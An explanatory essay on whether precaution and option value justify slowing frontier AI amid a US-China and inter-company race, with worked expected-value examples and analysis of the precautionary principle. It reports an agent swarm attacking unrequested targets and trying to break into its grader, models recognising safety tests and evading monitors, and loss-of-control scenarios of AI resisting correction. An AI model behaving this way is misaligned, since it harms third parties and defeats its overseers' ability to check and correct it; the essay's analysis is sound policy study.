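# The duty to avoid irreversible harm from frontier AI when companies and states are racing

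## The question and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the models being trained to surpass them. A handful of fiercely competing companies build it, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Several people leading this work say publicly that it could cause irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody could undo with any sacrifice people could bear, whatever they learned later. The gravest form is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can call for protective action before anyone has proved it. Whether such rules can justify limits on frontier AI is an open question, and it is even harder to say whether and how they apply when competitors continue without limits.

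Suppose a company has designed its next AI model. Its staff expect the model to speed up medical research and earn a great deal of money, but they also think there is some chance, say one in a hundred, that building and using it will cause an irreversible catastrophe. A rival is two months behind and shows no sign of stopping. The company can go ahead, go ahead more slowly, offer to wait if the rival waits too, or drop the model. Some patients would get treatment later if the company delays. Going ahead would expose everyone to the risk, and most of them have had no say. And if the company holds back, the main effect may be that the rival's model arrives first.

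Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

### What a limit could apply to

A company does three separable things with a model. It trains the model by running the enormous computation that produces it. It uses the model internally, for example to write code and to help design the next one. It releases the model, either as a paid service or by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy. A limit on any of these need not affect products already on sale. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building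 stronger models tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today.

It matters which of the three a rule covers, because the danger may arrive well before release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026. During that time, the models can work on their own successors. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This process, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers it the main cause of a drastic acceleration since the summer of 2026. A longer safety check before public release would not stop any of this, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays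 as pacing.

Pacing means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Much of that safety work is alignment, the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Rodriguez describes two ways to pace development. Under checkpoints, a company builds freely until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. The company must then prove that it can control the model before making it more capable. Under a speed limit, governments cap the computing power that may go into a single model and raise the cap slowly. Checkpoints burden companies very little when control is easy to prove, but they depend on the quality of the tests, and they apply only once the model already exists and could be stolen. A cap applies earlier, but engineers keep finding ways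 to get more capability from the same chips.

A pause is stricter because it stops an activity, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A ban forbids the activity until a new decision lifts it. Any of these limits can apply to any of the three activities. A government could ban the publication of certain weights without restricting training, or pause large training runs while leaving all finished models in use. An objection to a ban is therefore not in itself an objection to pacing, but much public argument about "stopping AI" confuses the two.

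### The race in late 2026

A race is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and loses time by taking care. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models have had similar scores. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a composite of coding, science, office work and general knowledge, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed both, and in November Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI moved up to second on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).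 By 6 December Google had drawn level with OpenAI, with both at 62 according to the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*.

The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Before the November releases, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI two points ahead of Anthropic on that index. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. This estimate may be too exact, since the margin of error on a single model's score is often wider than two points.

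The American lead over China is longer, but still only months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025. More recent estimates are similar. *China's AI runs on American chips* (Rodriguez) gives six and a half months in November 2026. ChinaTalk gives six to seven months, and suggests adding about two more for the time that American companies hold models back. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may widen to nine months.

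Other measures make the lead look much smaller. In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the lead had almost disappeared. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on one benchmark, where the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months separate the two countries, and scores bunch together on tests that are easy for strong models. When Artificial Analysis moved to harder and mostly private tests in October, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world to twelfth, as 祁 notes, although the model had not changed. The estimates in months are probably the better guide, but a government that wants to believe China is close behind can easily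 find a figure to support that belief.

The follower's speed also depends partly on the leader's. According to estimates collected by ChinaTalk, American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and the common assumption that China would continue at the same rate is too simple.

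The rewards for being first are large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales had passed $65 billion a year by August 2026. A company that holds back for even a week gives its rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers, Rodriguez observes, and once AI does all the work of AI research, a month's pause could set it back by far more than a month. States also have military advantage at stake. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei and a co-author (2025) expected AI that could design new weapons and urged Washington to secure a historic advantage. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules. As an American company, it has an obvious interest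 in that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Many researchers worry most about loss of control. Developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the model can come to pursue whatever earned the reward instead of what they intended. Avoiding correction, acquiring computing power or copying itself to machines its developers do not run would help a capable system pursue a wrong aim, whatever that aim was, and past some level of ability nobody could switch the system off.

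Some evidence supports the early steps of this story. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from such a disaster, so the step from there to irreversible harm remains an extrapolation. Testing does not settle the matter. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a safety test about half the time, and good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

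People can misuse a model that is working properly, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, describes a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, by British and American government institutes. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with hacking without objection, and in one attempt out of ten it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. It scored 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The lower score is only slightly reassuring, because nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

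A catastrophe could also leave everyone alive. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI did their work, a small group could hold power without anyone being able to remove it, perhaps permanently. Writers in the United States usually worry about the Chinese government doing this, but a company or an elected government could do it just as easily. This possibility complicates the case for restraint. Slowing down gives researchers more time to prevent a loss of control, but people who mainly fear domination by a rival state will consider the delay itself dangerous.

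### How likely people think it is

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower figures. The median specialist put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, dismisses the extinction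 scenario.

Some sceptics doubt the people giving the warnings more than the numbers. An Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* suggests that company leaders who echo such warnings may have self-interested motives, such as escaping a ruinously expensive contest, forming a cartel or heading off outside regulation. The column allows that the fears may prove grossly exaggerated, but still favours slowing down.

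All of these figures are judgements. Nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built such machines, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases as an insurer does for house fires. The estimates also cover different periods, such as thirty years or a century, and different outcomes, such as extinction or something wider. Most of them predate the models of 2026. Some people conclude that this is a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody can give the outcomes reliable probabilities.

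### Expected value, and whose duty it is

Such figures are usually used to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cost-benefit analysis then favors the option whose probability-weighted benefits most exceed its costs. Suppose the company's model is worth 100 units if all goes well, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of *L* units. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × *L*, which is positive as long as *L* is below 9,900. At 20%, the top of Hinton's range, the break-even point drops to 400. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it rises to about 26,000. (None of these people was estimating the risk from a single model, so the figures only show how much the break-even point depends on the probability used.) The calculation is also incomplete because it treats holding back as worth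 zero, when the value of holding back depends on what happens if the rival goes ahead.

Even a complete calculation would not settle whether slowing down is a matter of prudence or of duty. A prudent policy serves the aims of whoever adopts it. A company may slow down because an accident would ruin it, and if that danger passes, it may speed up again without wronging anybody. The company owes a duty to other people, in this case everyone who would bear the risk, and it can fail in that duty by taking the risk even if no harm results.

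What all developers ought to do together may also differ from what each ought to do alone. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together ought to slow down, it doesn't follow that any one of them ought to do so alone if its sacrifice would only change the order in which they finish. As a result, Rodriguez writes, every company might agree that a slowdown would be safer, but none wants to go first. Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping regardless of what rivals do, while conditional restraint means doing so provided that named rivals do the same.

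Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic commits on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Agreed limits on the rate of progress come only in later steps, which need the cooperation of other companies and then of other governments. Amodei adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Until someone specifies the size of that lead, a duty to slow down once the lead is safe has no defined starting point.

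## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A company that holds a model back in March can still release it in April, but if it releases the model in March, it may be unable to undo the release. In the 1970s economists worked out why this difference matters and how to quantify it. Their argument for waiting relies on weaker assumptions than most arguments for precaution, because it applies even to a decision-maker who is not risk-averse. It does require that somebody learn something useful during the wait, and supporters of a pause do not always say what that would be.

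### Degrees of irreversibility

How irreversible a harm is depends on how hard it would be to restore what people lost and whether anyone would still be able to do it. Human extinction is the most extreme case because no one would be left to learn from the mistake or discover a way to repair it.

Entrenched power comes close to being irreversible. In January 2026 Amodei listed an AI seizing power and autocratic states using AI for repression as plausible disasters, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. People could survive either one, and even harsh regimes have fallen after decades, but a ruler served by AI would not have to fear that soldiers or officials might disobey.

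If an AI copied itself onto machines outside its developer's control, like the persistent botnet that Amodei fears, people could still disconnect networks, wipe computers and write software to find the copies. Whether this works depends on how the AI's abilities compare with the defenders', and it would be expensive even if it did.

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, but the consequences may still be mild. The weights of a weak model from 2022 are as impossible to recall as those of a strong one, but they cause little concern. If a dangerous model is released, defenders can still limit the harm by repairing vulnerable software or guarding laboratory supplies. According to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, said in December 2026 that a model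 released anywhere can be a risk everywhere, and that independent evaluators should have access before a release.

People can reverse economic dependence on AI, but doing so gets harder over time. A hospital that began using a model last month can go back to its old methods in a week. After ten years, the staff who knew those methods will have retired, and the hospital may have nobody who can do the model's work.

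A hosted model, which users reach only through the company's own computers, is the easiest to withdraw because the company can switch it off within hours. But this helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and it cannot undo what the model has already done, such as producing a pathogen design that a user has saved or breaking into a power company. A reversible decision can therefore still lead to irreversible harm. Publishing a weak model's weights, though irreversible, may do no harm.

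### Option value

Option value is the extra value of keeping choices open until more is known. Two papers introduced the idea to environmental economics in 1974. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who does not know what the forests will be worth to later generations usually takes the average of their possible values and compares it with the value of the road. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the planner is risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly concluded that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

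Anthony Fisher later set out the simplest version of the model. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, considers a piece of land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't know today what the land will be worth in either state, but will know by the second period. The two choices open today have these values:

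Develop now: *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]

Wait: *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, 1 means developed land and 0 untouched land, and θ is whatever remains unknown until the second period. E is the expected value over θ. An owner who ignores the chance to learn would replace the last term of the second line with max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}, which means choosing today based on averages. Option value is the original term minus its replacement. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can always do what they would have done without them.

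*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest whose owner leaves it standing for now. If the forest turns out to contain valuable genetic information, keeping it yields 320 in total and clearing it yields 140. If it contains little of value, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. An owner who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. An owner who promises at the outset to keep it forever may get only 60, and one who clears it at once gives up the chance of 320.

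The argument has limits. The original proofs concern all-or-nothing choices, and economists have since argued about choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than most economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Option value may also be small. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the value of the forests to the rest of the world. For AI, too, estimating the danger better could matter more than refining the theory.

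In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) turned option value into a rule for regulators. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm but lack information about its size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Doing so requires some sacrifice, and regulators can sacrifice too much. The option need not take the form of a ban or even a delay. A company that hosts a model for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights has bought such an option, while users forgo whatever they would have gained from having their own copies.

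In June 2026 Anthropic asked for something similar on a larger scale. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Project is a critic, and disputes that recursive self-improvement will lead to an all-powerful AI. But working out the inspections and legal powers for a pause is much less burdensome than pausing, so someone who thinks the danger unlikely could consistently support the preparations and oppose the pause.

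### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model that is worth 100 if it is safe and causes a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10. If the company learns that the model is dangerous, it drops the model and gets nothing.

| Decision | Model safe (95%) | Model dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
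| Wait and learn for certain | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |
| Act now, if the company can undo it | 100 | −20 | 94 |

If the company acts now, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting nearly doubles this if it is certain to reveal the danger, and lowers it if it reveals nothing. The two waiting rows differ by 50, which is the option value of a perfectly informative wait. The expected loss from the delay is just 9.5, because the company loses the 10 only if the model is safe.

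Real tests are somewhere in between. If a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and gives no false alarms, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50*s*. This is more than 45 once *s* exceeds 19%, so even a rather poor test is good enough. That result depends heavily on the other figures, though. If the chance of danger were 1%, the test would have to catch 99% of dangerous models, and at 0.5% even a perfect test would not justify the delay. It also depends on false alarms. With the original figures, a test that catches half of the dangerous models is worth waiting for only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 18% of the safe ones.

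A larger loss strengthens the case for waiting over acting at once, but it may also make both options worse than not releasing the model at all. With a loss of 10,000, acting at once has an expected value of −405. Waiting and then releasing whatever passes the test has a positive expected value only if the test catches more than about 83% of dangerous models. If the test is weaker than that, the company should not release the model, even after waiting.

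The last row of the table shows how much the choice depends on irreversibility. If the company could undo the deployment at a loss of 20, acting now would yield 94, more than waiting would yield even if the wait revealed everything. Acting now remains better until the loss from undoing a mistake reaches 190. Economic dependence on the model can raise that loss, turning a decision that was safe to try into one that called for waiting, even if the model itself doesn't change.

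The example also shows why waiting is worthwhile only if something is learned. Fisher writes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and according to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. The 50 points of option value disappear when *s* is zero. They also disappear if the company would release the model whatever the test showed, because a rival was close behind or because it had already promised the product to customers. Fisher likewise notes that information is worth having only because the decision-maker is free to postpone.

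### What the extra time would be for

Amodei asks anyone who proposes a slowdown, "what would you do with the extra time?" In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, he thought there was no good answer. Models then could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

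In the worked example's terms, Amodei thinks that *s* was close to zero in 2023 and no longer is. He does not say how large it has become. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would spend the time on operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Better testing would raise *s* directly. Alignment research would make the model itself less dangerous, an effect the example has so far left out. If the company learns nothing during the wait about whether this particular model is dangerous, but researchers use the time to lower the chance of a loss from 5% to 4%, waiting is worth 46.4 and narrowly beats acting now. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could help both to raise *s* and to make the model less dangerous.

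Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the learning condition is easier to meet than the original model of a forest suggests. The owner of a forest can only wait to find out what is in it, while an AI developer can change how risky the technology is while learning about it. But this helps only if the company spends the time on safety. If the same researchers keep improving capabilities during the delay, the chance of a loss could rise.

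Amodei has an interest in the answer, because the coordinated slowdown he wants would preserve American developers' commercial advantage and their country's lead, and so would harm Anthropic much less than stopping alone. His claim about what researchers can study is still plausible. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gave researchers a real case of collective misbehaviour, which no 2023 model could have produced.

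Amodei's verdict on 2023 may be too harsh. Legislators and inspectors also learn with time, and they did not need capable models to start working out how one country could verify another's pause. He says that more time would allow necessary public deliberation, which was equally true in 2023. The stronger reason for not using the delay then is that a delay is most useful when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do permanent damage. Nobody knows exactly when that period begins or ends, and recursive self-improvement could make it short.

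Amodei's position has also changed less than it seems. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he was not at all an advocate of pausing the technology. In November 2026 he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He now wants slower progress, which would leave developers with a steady supply of new models to study.

Evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute suggests that this supply may become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The monitor is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down while working, or both. In May 2026, the institute drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight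 might deteriorate, in a report introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the relevant properties in pre-release tests of frontier models and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same results. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

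Weaker monitoring makes a hosted model less reversible in practice, since the company can withdraw only a model it has caught misbehaving. Suppose monitors catch half of all dangerous models after release, early enough to limit the loss to 20, and the test before release misses cases independently of them. The test must then catch 37% of dangerous models to be worth waiting for. If the monitors caught none, the figure would fall back to 19%. So worse monitoring strengthens the case for waiting, as long as the tests before release stay equally good. But those tests may get worse too, because testers also rely on a model's written reasoning to understand why it behaved as it did.

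This deterioration comes from new models rather than the passing of time. If developers stopped increasing capabilities for six months and studied the models they had, those models would be no harder to monitor at the end. If they instead spent the six months training successors and delayed only the release, they would probably end up with a system that was harder to understand. The institute's results are therefore a reason to slow training soon rather than promise to wait later. The institute did not test the effect of a slowdown, so this is an inference from a trend across models. Researchers might also find better ways to monitor models that show little of their reasoning.

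### What can only be learned by building

Amodei's own account contains an argument against waiting. The models he wants to study exist because nobody stopped AI development in 2023. If a government had halted all large training runs that year until researchers solved alignment, they would have had only the less capable models of the time to study.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a more detailed reason to think that some knowledge comes only with building and use. Developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so their tests are proxies. OpenAI found that models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Developers could not have discovered this from the tests alone. OpenAI also tracks signs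 of misalignment during training, which can show when a problem emerged and help staff decide whether to continue the run.

Deployment is instructive, though OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to its models. The worked example is therefore too simple in offering only a choice between acting and waiting. A company can train a model and keep it on isolated machines, or let a few hundred customers use it under close watch. Each step gives the company information that it would not get by waiting longer at the previous step.

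Developers can learn from mistakes in building AI only if people survive them. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because other bridges and engineers remain, but extinction would leave nobody to try again. The first dangerous system may also be the first one able to hide that it is dangerous. Weaker models provide some evidence about their successors, but that evidence is limited. OpenAI points out that one generation of models may easily recognize an environment as artificial even if the previous generation did not.

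At every stage, researchers would learn something from building the next model. If that were reason enough to build it, there would never be a point at which to stop. The prospect of learning justifies building the next model when a mistake with it would be recoverable and developers have studied the last model well enough to judge whether it would be. Racing undermines the second condition even where the first holds, because a company that replaces its model every few months may collect more incidents than it has time to understand.

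### Two objections to giving irreversibility special weight

One objection is that every act is irreversible in some respect, even spending an hour in a meeting or felling a tree. If every irreversible act called for precaution, people could do nothing. The OECD chapter acknowledges that the line between reversible and irreversible is blurred even in its own example. A second forest can grow where farmers cleared the first, and it may look much the same but have a different ecology.

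This is a good objection to any rule based only on whether an act is irreversible. Option value depends on how much the act rules out and how likely people are to want those options back once they know more. If undoing a mistake costs 20, irreversibility gives the company no reason to wait, but if it costs 1,000, a mediocre test is worth a delay. The lost hour rules out almost nothing that later information could make anyone want, whereas extinction rules out every later decision, including those unrelated to AI.

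The other objection, that delay also causes irreversible harm, is harder to answer. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If stronger AI would bring cures sooner, some patients will die during any slowdown who would otherwise have lived. Sunstein writes that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem, and that regulation can itself cause them. The OECD chapter finds the same problem in climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate lost to warming can be recovered.

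These deaths should be counted in the loss from waiting, and the theory of option value gives no reason to count them less than other deaths. If they raise that loss from 10 to 30, the test must catch 57% of dangerous models, instead of 19%, to justify waiting. Once the loss passes about 53, more than half of the whole benefit, even a perfect test would not justify waiting. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the length of the delay and on how much medicine would gain from stronger models. Patients would keep whatever help existing models already give.

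The harm from a slowdown builds up month by month, and a government can end the slowdown if it finds the harm too great or the danger from AI smaller than it feared. That would not bring back people who died waiting for cures, but it could prevent further deaths from the delay. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could revise the decision, and the cures would be lost along with everything else.

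This difference holds only while the slowdown is reversible. A law may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, because the agency that enforces it and the companies that profit from it will defend it. In a race, a company or country that delays can also lose its lead for good. If a dictatorship took the lead and used it to make its power permanent, waiting would have been the irreversible choice, and the case for keeping options open would have favoured going ahead.

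## What the precautionary principle says, and whether it defeats itself

Calculating an option value requires figures for the chance of danger, the size of the loss and the quality of the tests, and for frontier AI these figures are largely guesses. Lawyers and philosophers developed the precautionary principle for decisions like this one, where the possible harm is grave and the evidence is incomplete. But if holding back could let a dictatorship gain a permanent lead, it also risks irreversible harm, and a rule against risking such harm seems to forbid holding back as well.

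### The three parts of the principle

The principle has many wordings. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that they all share one structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe and then criticise. A harm condition specifies what an activity might do, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the causal link, and a remedy specifies the response:

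If an activity might cause harm *H*, and the evidence for the link reaches standard *K*, then someone must apply remedy *R*.

Different entries for *H*, *K* and *R* produce very different principles.

| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not treat the uncertainty as grounds for delaying cost-effective protection |
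| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links still unproved | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Impose the precaution |

Governments agreed on the Rio wording at a United Nations conference. Under it, a government can no longer put off affordable protection on the ground that "full scientific certainty" is missing. But Turner and Hartzell note that people who take no precautions at all still comply, so long as they do not use the uncertainty to justify themselves.

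About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread Statement at a conference in Wisconsin. They wanted "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" to carry the burden of proof, and an open and democratic process to examine every alternative, including not going ahead.

Suppose critics describe a credible way in which a company's next model could escape control. A rule like Rio's bars the company from replying that nobody has proved the danger, but still lets it argue that waiting would cost too much or that a rival would go ahead anyway. A rule like Wingspread's requires the company to show that the model is safe enough before it proceeds. The difference matters most when neither side can show whether the model is safe enough, because work can then continue under a rule like Rio's but must stop under one like Wingspread's.

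Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak versions such as Rio's unobjectionable, since people already buy smoke detectors and wear seatbelts against hazards that are far from certain. Some critics go further and call them trivial. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), disagrees. He reads the Rio idea as a "meta-precautionary principle", a limit on which decision rules a government may use. The government should avoid any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot begin without reliable probabilities. The history of regulation supports him. With asbestos, for example, people disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved the link to lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*).

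### Acts, evidence and procedure

As a rule for choosing acts, the precautionary principle tells people what to do once its conditions hold. If credible evidence suggests that a training run could lead to an existential catastrophe, an AI version could forbid starting it until safeguards have made that outcome very unlikely. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a more drastic version, which rules out every option with any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. This version may leave no options, and if any remain, it does not help anyone choose among them.

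As a rule about evidence, the precautionary principle is a rule about what regulators should assume while they are unsure. If tests leave it unclear whether an AI model can help someone design a pathogen, regulators should assume that it can until better tests show otherwise. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing a real effect, and this rule reverses that priority. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. An AI regulator could likewise assume that users will eventually get more out of a model than the testers did. A regulator can act as if a model were dangerous without believing that it is, just as a toxicologist does not believe that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats. This is a reply to critics who object that such a habit distorts beliefs over time.

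As a rule about procedure, the principle governs how people reach a decision. Applied to AI, it would bar a developer from beginning a training run above a stated size until an independent body had accepted its written argument that the run was safe enough. Amodei's proposals for American law are mostly of this kind. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of one that was too dangerous.

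### The self-defeat objection

Manson's catastrophe principle is the easiest version to refute. Applied to AI, the refutation runs as follows:

1. If an activity might possibly cause a catastrophe, nobody may do it.
2. Training a more capable model might possibly cause a catastrophe.
3. So nobody may train one, and developers must pause.
4. A pause might possibly cause a catastrophe too.
5. So, by the first premise, nobody may pause.

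Developers must either train or pause, and the rule forbids both. Manson compares the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. For all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of caution and rewards those who follow the evidence, so the same reasoning also recommends unbelief. Premises 2 and 4 are both hard to deny when "possibly" means only that nobody can rule something out, so premise 1 is the one to give up.

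Sunstein's objection is harder to escape because the strong principle he attacks requires some minimal scientific plausibility, rather than bare possibility. It then presumes in favour of strict regulation, even at high cost. He argues that regulation usually creates plausible dangers too. It can deprive people of benefits, as when slow drug approval keeps a useful medicine from patients. It can also replace one risk with another, since a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The expense itself can lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. By the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the limit could have caused nearly 30 deaths. He does not endorse that estimate, but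 his argument requires only that a reasonable person might, because the strong principle applies to any plausible danger.

An AI pause has the first two problems. If careful developers stop, a careless one may build the same system a few months later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as rejecting a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A pause might also leave everyone exposed for longer to other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, if a stronger model would have found a defence.

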